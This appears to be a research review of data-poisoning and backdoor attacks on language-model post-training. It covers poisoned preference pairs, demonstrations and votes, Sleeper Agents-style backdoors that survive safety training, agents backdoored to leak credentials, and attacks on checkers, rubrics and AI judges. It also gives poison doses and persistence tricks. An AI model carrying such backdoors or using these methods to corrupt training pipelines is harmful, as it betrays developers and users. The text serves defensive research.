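Fu and colleagues suggest that an attack's success may depend on how often the clean model already mentions the target. This roughly fits Llama-3-8B, whose clean version mentioned Trump most often of the four. It doesn't fit Qwen-1.5-14B, which never mentioned Starbucks after training on clean data but did so in 97.5% of its answers after poisoning. Model size doesn't explain the differences either. In the Qwen-2.5 family, success rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion.

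They also varied the poison fraction from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a log-linear relationship. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla it is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoned share of the preference pairs. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the number of mentions by about 4.2. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a small amount of poison can change a model's behaviour dramatically, but their equation implies nearly the opposite. At 0.1% poison, mentions would rise by only 15%, from about 0.06% of answers to 0.07%.

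The relationship also can't hold at high poisoning rates. For Trump and the same model, the fitted equation predicts that poisoning 3% of the pairs would put the name in 189% of answers. The team used only one dataset size for this test, so the results can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned pairs mattered.

A second attack aimed to lower the quality of a model's answers. It poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, by adding a trigger to about 3,100 pairs and swapping their labels. An open reward model's helpfulness scores for the triggered answers fell by 21 to 58 points, but its honesty scores fell by at most 12. Fu and colleagues also used stated years as triggers. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score dropped from about 63 to 27 for the two years in the poisoned data, and was still only 28 and 32 for the next two years, which the training data never mentioned.

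### Poison in demonstrations against poison in pairs

An appendix to the same study gives the most direct comparison of SFT and DPO. Fu and colleagues put the content attack into the SFT data of three models and compared the results with those from poisoned DPO. The table shows average attack success, with the lowest and highest results among the four targets in brackets.

| Model | Poison at the SFT stage | Poison at the DPO stage |
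|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 86.4 (67.7–96.5) | 3.6 (1.3–8.8) |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.3 (88.8–98.9) | 42.5 (5.6–86.1) |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 96.7 (93.0–98.4) | 81.9 (64.8–97.5) |

Every model was easier to poison through SFT than through DPO, and most of the differences in vulnerability between models disappeared under SFT. Phi-2 looked almost immune under DPO but was nearly as vulnerable as the others when its demonstrations were poisoned. Its apparent resistance therefore came from how it responded to DPO, and developers shouldn't treat it as a general property of the model.

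The comparison is imperfect because the appendix doesn't restate the poison fraction for SFT, and the SFT runs used smaller batches, which would mean twice as many updates for the same number of records. Inserting a name also suits SFT well, because its loss has the largest gradients on unlikely words. Still, twice as many updates would hardly account for a rise from 3.6 to 86.4.

### What ordinary users can do with votes

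All these attackers could edit prompts, labels or answers, but the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study could only submit prompts and vote. They trained mainly with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses single answers marked as liked or disliked and doesn't need pairs. Most of their results come from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model from 2023.

A user can't upvote a false answer that the model never gives, and upvoting one that it always gives changes almost nothing. In the two-answer model, if the user upvotes the planted answer and downvotes the ordinary one, KTO's first push, averaged over the user's attempts, is $\beta p(1-p)/2$. This is largest when the two answers are equally likely. Hillel and colleagues therefore used prompts under which the model would sometimes give the false answer, and their test models did so in 43% to 68% of attempts.

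This avoids the sampling problem that slows poisoned reinforcement learning. The attacker's prompt makes the model give the false answer often enough to collect votes, and KTO then trains on the stored text. But the new preference also has to carry over from these contrived prompts to ordinary questions.

Each training set in the table had 2,000 records, 10% of which were poisoned. In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between a true or safe answer and the attacker's answer.

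| Planted behaviour | Method | Attacker's answer chosen in multiple-choice tests | Attacker's answer written in open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | KTO | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | KTO | 80.7%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Belief in an invented animal | DPO | About 11% | 5% |

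The multiple-choice figures greatly overstate how well the attack would work in ordinary use. With up to 5,000 records, 40% of them poisoned, the models still gave their original answers to open questions about the invented animal and the news. With 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, they gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more likely to do so.

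On multiple-choice questions, DPO had far weaker effects than KTO, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods' effects as comparable. They don't make clear whether the 11% they report for DPO is the final rate or an increase over the original model. Either way, it is well below the 51% to 65% that KTO produced with the same prompts and data.

In the easier test, the attack still worked when the poisoned records were heavily diluted. With 100 poisoned records among 10,000 ordinary ones, models trained with KTO chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% for the unpoisoned model. That suggests the number of poisoned records mattered more than their share, as in SFT. Hillel and colleagues propose that honest votes on unrelated topics don't contradict the planted preference, so adding more of them doesn't cancel it. However, the 34% baseline makes this a fairly easy target.

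The developers who treat votes as low-risk are therefore only partly right. One user could supply a few hundred votes, and ordinary users' votes may not outweigh them. But on this evidence, votes are much more effective at shifting the model between two responses it might already give than at teaching it a new claim.

### Preferring an answer without writing it

The October 2026 paper *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* more directly measured the gap between preferring an answer and writing it. Its main experiments poisoned SFT data, but an appendix reports DPO on HH-RLHF pairs, 10% of which were poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer expressed an unrequested negative view of one topic, while the rejected answer gave similar information without that view. The starting models were public SFT versions of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

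| Measure | Pythia-2.8B, before | Pythia-2.8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs on which the model found the attacker's answer more likely | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| New prompts on the topic that drew a negative view | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

The example with many possible answers predicts this kind of gap, and the researchers offer a similar explanation.

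Part of the gap could also be a failure to generalize, because the team measured the preference on training pairs but the behaviour on new prompts. Testing the preference on new pairs, or asking the models to answer the training prompts, would separate the two explanations. The team also ran each setting only once.

The same paper's SFT attacks succeeded on 82% to 100% of held-out prompts with 2% to 10% poison. These experiments support the same conclusion as the *PoisonBench* comparison, but they are weaker evidence because they used different tasks and mostly different models. Even when an attack is weak, the poisoned data can still appeal to a careless developer. The poisoned DPO data, for example, raised Qwen's helpfulness score from 58.2 to 76.5.

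### What theory adds

Nika and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the two-answer model. They find that DPO becomes harder to poison than RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the reference model. When there is no clean data, the number of poisoned pairs that DPO requires is at least roughly

$$n_{\text{DPO}} \gtrsim 3.6\,\lambda\,\big(d-\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)^2$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the weights of the target and reference models, $\varepsilon$ is the error the attacker will tolerate, and $\lambda$ is the strength of an extra penalty on changes to the weights. For RLHF, the number needed is at most about $3.6\,\lambda\,\lVert\omega\rVert^2$, where $\omega$ denotes the reward-model weights that would make the target optimal. Nika and colleagues compare the two bounds, with clean data included, and find that the minimum ratio of DPO's requirement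 to RLHF's rises with $d$.

The contradiction comes mostly from the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that reinforcement learning reaches its optimum, which leaves out the difficulty of sampling a rare answer. The bound for DPO also depends on the extra penalty $\lambda$, which the standard DPO loss doesn't have, and the bound goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. Clean data weakens the result further. The lower bound falls by one for every clean pair, so it may be uninformative for a large dataset and a moderately distant target. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt that DPO is always the easier target, but it can't be used to predict the outcome of an ordinary training run.

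Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study attackers who can flip existing labels but can't add pairs. For log-linear models, in which the log-odds between two answers are a weighted sum of fixed features, they prove that flipping a label changes DPO's gradient by the same amount at every point in training. In the two-answer model, for example, an honest pair pushes $z$ down by $\beta\sigma(\beta(z-z_0))$ and a flipped one pushes it up by $\beta\sigma(-\beta(z-z_0))$, so flipping the label always changes the push by $\beta$.

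An attacker can therefore add up the effects of flips in advance. To hold the model at a chosen target, the flips have to cancel the pull of the clean data there. If $g$ is the clean loss's gradient at the target, the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. A small $\beta$ appears to make the attack more expensive, but it also weakens the clean data's pull, so the formula doesn't conflict with the finding that lower values of $\beta$ made Llama 2 easier to poison. The bound gives only a minimum. Depending on which pairs the dataset contains, no set of flips may be enough, and deciding whether one exists is computationally hard in general.

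*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* describes how an attacker can reduce the number of labels they need to flip. The reduction is largest when a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, because many different patterns of labels then lead to the same reward function. Adding features to a fixed representation never lowers the number of flips needed and can raise it, while adding preference data gives the attacker more redundancy to exploit. The analysis assumes that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset, which an insider or a data supplier might, but a single annotator usually couldn't.

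### Defences and their costs

Pathmanathan and colleagues had little success finding poisoned pairs with filters that look for unusual records. Neither the model's internal representations nor its gradients separated poisoned pairs from clean ones, even when 5% of the data was poisoned and the backdoor worked. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned ones. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs when the attacker had chosen them carefully but few when the attacker had chosen them at random, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to expect.

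A much harsher filter worked better, though it discarded 90% of the preference data. Fu and colleagues kept only the UltraFeedback pairs that scored highest for instruction-following. The attack's effect on helpfulness then fell from 48.0 to 8.4 points for Llama-3-8B and from 50.2 to 6.4 for Qwen-1.5-14B. They didn't compare this with keeping a random 10%, so some of the benefit may come from having fewer poisoned pairs and training steps.

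A safety filter on the finished model's answers barely helped, lowering the score of the attack on Llama-3-8B's helpfulness from 48.0 to 47.5. This makes sense, because an unhelpful answer isn't necessarily unsafe. Two kinds of corrective training nearly eliminated the brand and politics backdoors, but the first requires knowing the trigger and the second requires having the poisoned records. The second also overcorrected, so that Llama-3-8B stopped mentioning any of the four targets, including Trump, whom the clean model mentioned in 36 of 8,552 answers.

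Changing the loss helped only a little. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four alternatives on Llama-2-7B, measuring the average damage to helpfulness and harmlessness. The damage was 30.0 points with ordinary DPO and 28.6 with robust DPO (rDPO), a variant designed for mislabelled pairs. rDPO corrects for labels that are wrong at random, but a backdoor's false labels all favour the same kind of answer. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which limits how far training can widen the gap between two answers, reduced the damage most, to 22.7. But the IPO model's answers to prompts without the trigger also differed more from those of a clean model.

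Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence against deliberately flipped preference labels. The size of a flip's effect doesn't depend on which answer the label prefers, so a developer can calculate it for every pair without knowing which labels are false. Their Trim-K method removes the $K$ pairs whose flips could do the most damage, and a softer version gives those pairs less weight. For log-linear models, they prove a limit on how far any $K$ flips can move the training gradient from its clean value.

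Trimming can distort training even when nobody has attacked. Guarding against flips in 5% of the pairs can shift the average gradient by up to a tenth of the largest gradient any one pair could produce. The developer also has to guess $K$. In experiments on three preference datasets, Yang and colleagues found that trimming helped most when the attacker had flipped high-impact pairs, and that the softer version kept more of the clean data's influence.

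Their guarantee covers only flipped labels. The proof assumes that the features are fixed, but an attacker who also adds a trigger to the prompts, as Rando and Tramèr's annotator did, changes them, as does a data supplier who writes new answers. Among models that aren't log-linear, only small ones have been tested so far.

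## What happens when poison must pass through several training stages?

Clean training at a later stage can almost completely remove a backdoor planted by poisoned demonstrations, but poison at the later stage can preserve it. Sanderson and colleagues found both effects in 2026, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also found that a poisoned reward model had almost no effect after clean SFT but could be effective after poisoned SFT. These results seem to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training. The two studies differ most in how much training planted the backdoor and in whether the later clean training dealt with the same behaviour. These differences probably matter more than model size.

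### Poisoning one stage or both

Sanderson and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. To poison the SFT data, they took some of its 4,500 refusals, added a trigger to each harmful request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. The next stage was either DPO or PPO on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs. They poisoned some of these pairs with the SFT trigger, using Rando and Tramèr's method, and reused the pairs' prompts for PPO.

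They tested each finished model on 250 harmful requests that it had not seen in training, with and without the trigger, and counted the requests it complied with. A bare promise to help counted as much as detailed instructions, so they also had a clean reward model score the answers. The test requests came from the same collection as the refusals, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of harm.

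The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of records, assuming they used all of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs. The DPO results are from Qwen3 1.7B.

| Poisoned demonstrations | Poisoned preference pairs | Later stage | Compliance with triggered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (2%) | – | None | Over 90% |
| Up to 180 (4%) | 0 | DPO | 0% |
| 0 | 640 (1.5%) | DPO | 92.8% |
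| 0 | 850 (2%) | DPO | 100% |
| 22 (0.5%) | 425 (1%) | DPO | 100% |
| 90 (2%) | 212 (0.5%) | DPO | 60.8% |
| 90 (2%) | 0 | PPO | Near zero in all four models |
| 0 | 2,130 (5%) | PPO | Near zero |
| 90 (2%) | 2,130 (5%) | PPO | High in larger models, near zero in Qwen3 1.7B |

Sanderson and colleagues describe a "single-attacker illusion", in which each attack looks negligible by itself but the two together are dangerous. This fits the PPO results well but not the DPO results, where poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave 92.8% compliance without any SFT poisoning.

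They also compare attacks by adding up the percentages from the two stages, which is misleading because one percent of the refusals is 45 records and one percent of the preference pairs is about 425. By their count, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs is equivalent to poisoning 1.5% of the pairs alone, but the combined attack uses about 30% fewer records, roughly 450 instead of 640. They also present the attack that reached only 60.8% as using more poison, 2.5% in total, but it used only about 300 records. Splitting the poison between the stages therefore looks even more efficient than they suggest, at least if a demonstration is as easy to plant as a preference pair.

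They call the combination of SFT and DPO "additive" and that of SFT and PPO "complementary". "Additive" is a little loose. The poisoned demonstrations had no effect after clean DPO, so adding the two separate effects would give them no role in the combined attack. The practical difference is that poisoned DPO can plant the backdoor on its own, while the poisoned reward model could not.

### What the reward model had to work with

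The PPO results support the argument that reinforcement strengthens an answer only if the model already produces it. If the model writes one answer to each of the 2,130 triggered prompts and complies 90% of the time, it produces about 1,900 harmful answers for the reward model to reward. If it complies only once in 10,000 attempts, it will probably produce none. The real rates on HH-RLHF's prompts were probably different, since many of those prompts are milder than the test requests, but the contrast would still be large.

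The results for Llama-3 8B fit this account especially well. The clean reward model scored Llama's answers as more harmful with the trigger than without it only when both stages contained poison. With 5% of the preference pairs poisoned, about 22 poisoned demonstrations were enough to separate the two sets of scores clearly, and adding more poisoned demonstrations widened the gap.

Sanderson and colleagues also tried different triggers at the two stages, as two attackers unaware of each other might. They poisoned 1% of Llama's refusals with one trigger and 3% of the reward model's pairs with another. After PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the reward model's trigger had almost none. The poisoned demonstrations had taught Llama to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger that the reward model didn't reward. This suggests that for the attack to work, the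 model has to produce the behaviour on the same prompts that earn the false reward, although the doses were also lower than in the main experiment.

With DPO, the later attack had the stronger effect. Llama's answers scored 1.14 on average without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger, and using both triggers gave nearly the same scores as the DPO trigger alone. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained a second backdoor into Qwen3-8B agents that already had one. The first backdoor disappeared in about 56% of cases, but in some of the others its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action.

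Preference poisoning can fail even when poisoned SFT has already taught the model the behaviour. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, PPO still left Qwen3 1.7B's triggered answers almost indistinguishable from its untriggered ones. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. A small reward model might also have learned the reversed preference less well, and testing the reward model directly would show whether it had.

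Two other details make the PPO results less certain. The paper's main chart of success rates for combinations of SFT and reward-model poison is probably mislabeled as Qwen 1.7B, since it shows the attack succeeding and the text describes that model as entirely resistant. The researchers also trained all the weights in SFT and DPO but used LoRA for PPO, with a higher learning rate to compensate, so the DPO and PPO runs differ in more than the algorithm.

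### Dormant or gone?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training only deactivates the backdoor, because compliance is high when the later stage is poisoned too. But the clean and poisoned preference stages were separate training runs. In the poisoned runs, the model entered the later stage with a working backdoor, and the false preferences may have kept it working. The comparison doesn't show a backdoor returning after clean training had suppressed it.

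Their three-stage experiment is a better test. They put a clean DPO stage between poisoned SFT and PPO with a 5% poisoned reward model. If the backdoor had only been dormant, the poisoned reward might have revived it, but it stayed largely suppressed in both Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B. When they poisoned the DPO stage instead of SFT, the backdoor lasted through PPO. The result doesn't prove that clean DPO erased every trace of the backdoor. If a backdoor almost never fires, PPO has almost no backdoored outputs to reinforce, so the backdoor could remain in the weights without reappearing.

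Other experiments have found such remnants. Huang and colleagues trained their agents to ignore the second backdoor, whose trigger they knew, and this also removed nearly all the surviving original backdoors. But they could still find signs of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of a model that now behaved normally. In a replication of *Sleeper Agents*, described in the post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers suppressed several backdoors by training the models to answer everything in the style of a pirate. The backdoors returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again.

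### Why the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors survived

Hubinger and colleagues built two kinds of backdoor. One made a model write insecure code when the prompt stated a later year, and the other made it repeat a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a fixed string. The year trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). SFT, reinforcement for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoors. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalizes it. In some settings, it only taught the models to recognize the real trigger more precisely.

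Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but the replication casts doubt on model size as the main cause. Its researchers trained the hostile-phrase backdoor into Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then trained them on ordinary helpful answers. This second round of SFT failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five models and mostly removed it in the fifth, which had 70 billion parameters. The most durable backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model, the same size as the largest that Sanderson and colleagues used. The two findings on size don't directly conflict, though, because the replication didn't include any later reinforcement and the original study compared sizes only for reinforcement.

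Later work is also inconsistent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoor survival rose steeply with model size, but its largest model had only 4 billion parameters. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found no steady trend between 3 and 30 billion parameters.

The studies differ far more in the amount of poisoned training than in model size. Sanderson and colleagues needed 90 poisoned demonstrations and a single pass to get a strong backdoor. The replication of *Sleeper Agents*, whose researchers followed the original as closely as they could, used 50,000 to 235,000 triggered examples. Longer training generally made the backdoor harder to remove, and earlier replication attempts with fewer examples had produced backdoors that ordinary SFT could remove. Zhang,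 Rando and colleagues had already named the "large amounts of malicious data" as a limitation of Hubinger and colleagues' work in their 2024 paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*.

The replication's most durable backdoor came from its smallest training set, which had 100,000 examples, so amount can't be the whole explanation either. The form of the examples seems to matter, but not predictably. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted longer when the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, but the replication found the opposite. The replication also found that the choice of optimizer could affect whether a backdoor survived. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), an attacker who controlled part of a shared training process added a backdoor to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Later safety training erased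 the backdoor when the attacker had added it all at once, but when the attacker had added it gradually, it still worked more than 60% of the time.

These backdoors often looked equally strong at first. All five in the replication started with a 100% success rate. Souly and colleagues used different mixtures of clean and poisoned data to plant a language-switching backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each version reached nearly perfect success, but clean pretraining then weakened them at different rates. A high success rate just after poisoning therefore doesn't show that a backdoor will last.

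### Did the later training address the same behaviour?

Whether the trigger appeared in later training can't by itself explain why Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived while the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments vanished. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in later training, which might explain the survival in *Sleeper Agents*, but Sanderson and colleagues' clean DPO and PPO data didn't contain the trigger either. If the trigger did appear in Hubinger and colleagues' safety training, the survival of their backdoors is even more surprising.

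The sampling argument also doesn't easily explain why the backdoor disappeared under clean PPO. Without the trigger, the model rarely gives the harmful answer, so the clean reward model has few chances to penalize it. Training rewarded harmless answers to thousands of prompts about harm, and the model probably generalized this to similar prompts with a trigger attached. Sanderson and colleagues' trigger was ordinary language, which may have made this easier. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which one round of safety retraining nearly removed some backdoors, while those with a different trigger design still worked after several rounds.

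If this is right, clean training should remove a backdoor most easily when the clean data covers the planted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues ran the clearest test of this, because they planted four behaviours in the same way. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with up to 7 billion parameters, then applied clean SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety. Producing gibberish, leaking the prompt and favouring false claims or chosen products all measurably survived, but compliance with harmful requests, which the safety data directly opposed, did not. However, the models often produced garbled text when given the trigger for harmful compliance, so they may never have learned that behaviour properly.

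Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens so that an agent would run an attacker's command when it met a trigger. They then measured how often at least one of 32 attempts contained the command. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this happened 92.0% of the time after clean SFT, 91.3% after clean DPO and 92.7% after clean GRPO. The DPO stage used HH-RLHF safety preferences, the same kind of data that removed harmful compliance in Sanderson and colleagues' models, but those preferences have little to do with terminal commands. The percentages make the backdoor look more reliable than it was, since a rate of about 8% per attempt would give 92.7% over 32 attempts if every prompt were equally vulnerable.

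Zhan and colleagues separated the effects of clean SFT and clean reinforcement learning. They gave coding agents a backdoor that sent private credentials to an attacker, using 2,345 triggered examples paired with normal ones. They then trained the agents on clean software tasks, first with SFT and then with GRPO.

| Model | After planting | After clean SFT | After clean GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
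| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean SFT did most of the weakening of the backdoor, and clean GRPO changed almost nothing. The sampling argument predicts GRPO's small effect. Without the trigger, the agents sent no credentials in any of 100 test cases, so training with a reward for solving software problems had no such behavior to discourage. In another test, with the trigger placed early in the task, the attack's success rate on the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO, but with only 100 test cases, that could easily be chance.

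Whether clean reinforcement removes a backdoor therefore depends on what it rewards. This may explain part of the conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, since training for harmless conversation doesn't teach a model much about secure code. It explains the survival of the hostile phrase less well, because a reward for harmlessness should penalize that phrase whenever the model produces it. The amount of training used to instill the backdoor seems a better explanation for the phrase's survival.

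### An experiment that could settle it

All these comparisons change several things at once. To separate their effects, an experiment could plant two backdoors, harmful compliance and the hostile phrase, in copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model, using about 90 triggered examples for some copies and 50,000 for others. All copies would then go through the same clean DPO or PPO stage, without the trigger. If harmful compliance survived only in the copies with 50,000 examples, the amount of poisoned training would be the main cause. If the hostile phrase survived even with 90 examples, how closely the clean data matches the planted behaviour would matter more.

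Repeating this with a 70-billion-parameter model would test the effect of size, and adding the trigger to some of the clean prompts would test the effect of its absence from the clean data. Each model should then undergo another round of ordinary training, whether its backdoor survived or was suppressed, because in the replication a backdoor sometimes disappeared early in clean SFT and returned later in the same run.

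### What a test of one stage can miss

Suppose a developer buys demonstrations and preference data and checks each dataset separately. The new demonstrations, followed by PPO with a trusted reward model, produce a safe assistant. Trusted demonstrations, followed by PPO with a reward model trained on the new preferences, also produce a safe assistant. Both datasets pass, yet an assistant trained on both could comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger appears. Sanderson and colleagues could see this only because they knew the trigger, and a developer testing the whole pipeline would not know it.

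In the separate-trigger experiment, two unrelated attackers gained little from each other's work, which suggests that the greater danger is one supplier, contractor or insider who can reach both datasets and use the same trigger in each. Keeping the sources of demonstrations and preferences separate would make this attack harder. A trusted DPO stage before PPO also helped in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, but it would offer much less protection against a behaviour that its data didn't cover, or an attacker who could poison the DPO data.

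An attacker can also give an agent extra training before release to help its backdoor survive the clean stages. Zhan and colleagues did this without access to the developer's data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the extra training raised the backdoor's success rate after clean SFT from 20% to 74%, and the rate was 76% after GRPO. The finished agent solved 9% of a set of benchmark tasks, the same share as the agent with the ordinary backdoor, so its performance on those tasks would not have revealed the attack.

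## Are checkers, rubrics and AI judges safer than learned reward models?

Checkers, rubrics and AI judges are safer than learned reward models against one kind of attack, the poisoning of preference labels. Neither a checking program nor a general-purpose AI judge working from a rubric uses these labels, so flipping them, as Rando and Tramèr did, would have no effect. But an attacker can corrupt other things these graders depend on. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers planted a backdoor by adding about 200 prompts without changing the checker, tripled a judge's scores by poisoning 1% of its training data, and shifted a judge's preferences by rewording its rubric.

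The evidence is strongest for checkers, because only the checker experiment trained a model with on-policy reinforcement learning. The judge and rubric experiments did not include this stage, at which poisoned reward models often failed to affect the assistant. Research on judges with deliberately added biases fills part of this gap.

### What each grader depends on

A checker's reward depends on its answer key or tests, and on how it extracts and compares answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic graders' errors, many of which come from settings and tests. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different forms. On a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests in 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

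An AI judge has more inputs. In slightly adapted notation, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write its verdict as

$$R = P_\phi(X, C)$$

where $X$ is the answer or answers under review, $\phi$ is the judge's weights, and $C$ is the rest of the judge's prompt, including its instructions, rubric and worked examples. Software then extracts a score from the judge's text and may average several runs. A change to any of these can change the reward.

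With a rubric, the judge usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the decisions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ (negative for undesirable features), and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds the feature and 0 if not.

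Suppose the rubric for the laptop question gives a weight of 3 to comparing prices, 5 to discussing battery life and −2 to making unsupported claims. One answer covers prices and battery life but makes an unsupported claim, so it scores 0.8. Another covers only prices and makes no unsupported claims, so it scores 0.5. If someone adds a criterion with a weight of 5 for naming a specific laptop, which only the second answer does, the first answer drops to 0.53 and the second rises to 0.67. This reverses the ranking, even though the new criterion sounds reasonable and the judge has made no mistakes.

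| Grader | Source of the reward | What an attacker could corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A score fitted to preference data | Preference labels, stored answers, prompts |
| Checking program | A comparison with a key, or a set of tests | Prompts, answer keys, tests, settings |
| Fine-tuned AI judge | Verdicts learned from past verdicts | The judge's training data, as well as its prompt |
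| General-purpose judge with a rubric | Decisions on each criterion, combined by weight | Wording, weights, worked examples |

### When the answer key is wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models trained on wrong answer keys did 8% to 10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than models trained on clean data. Some researchers had suggested that, with newer forms of RLVR, models could learn almost as well from wrong keys as from correct ones, but the supposedly all-wrong datasets behind this conclusion contained correct answers, which Zhu and Kang removed. Real annotation errors in a dataset for turning questions into database queries lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%. A developer has a good chance of noticing such ordinary damage to a model's abilities.

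*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answer keys by whether the model ever produces the same wrong answer. If it sometimes does, the checker rewards the mistake. If it never does, every attempt earns 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt under GRPO.

A grader's average error rate says little about whether it contains a backdoor. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors using a quantity called Youden's index:

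$$J = \text{share of correct answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}$$

The model still learns to answer correctly if $J$ is positive, though more slowly, but it learns to give wrong answers if $J$ is negative. Suppose a grader is always right on 98% of prompts and always wrong on the 2% that contain a trigger. If correct answers are equally common on both sets of prompts, the grader's overall $J$ is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, which looks excellent even though $J$ is −1 on the triggered prompts.

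Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their review that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can ruin it. In one controlled experiment they describe, a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word cut a model's arithmetic accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

### A backdoor through an unmodified checker

Guo and colleagues trained five models with GRPO on 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming problems, and added 200 poisoned prompts to each set, or about 2% on average. The poisoned prompts made the reward depend on unsafe output. The checker still correctly compared results with the stored answers, but this gave no protection because it could not check whether the rest of the answer was safe.

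The table shows the percentage of triggered harmful requests that drew a harmful answer. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Before training | Poisoned mathematics | Poisoned science | Poisoned code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1 | 74.4 | 71.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 67.1 | 61.9 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1 | 64.3 | 60.5 | 62.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 73.2 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
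| Llama-3-8B | 9.0 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 76.3 |

Training on the same tasks without poison raised these rates by at most 2.5 points, so the poisoned prompts caused nearly all of the increase.

Guo and colleagues say the trigger degrades safety by an average of 73%, but that figure doesn't match the averages across the 15 poisoned runs in the table. The success rate averaged 69%, up 55 percentage points from 14% before training. The share of requests that drew no harmful answer fell from 86% to 31%, a relative fall of 64%.

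The percentages also depend on repeated attempts, because the researchers sampled eight answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful. If every request were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a 69% success rate over eight attempts would mean that about 14% of single answers were harmful, compared with about 2% before training. Requests differ in practice, so the true single-answer rates are probably higher. The backdoor is still much less reliable on a single attempt than the 69% figure suggests.

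The attack fits the argument that reinforcement amplifies only what a model already produces. The model answered each of the 200 poisoned prompts eight times in each of five training passes, for 8,000 answers. If even 2% of its answers had been unsafe at the start and that rate had not changed, the checker would have had about 160 unsafe answers to reward.

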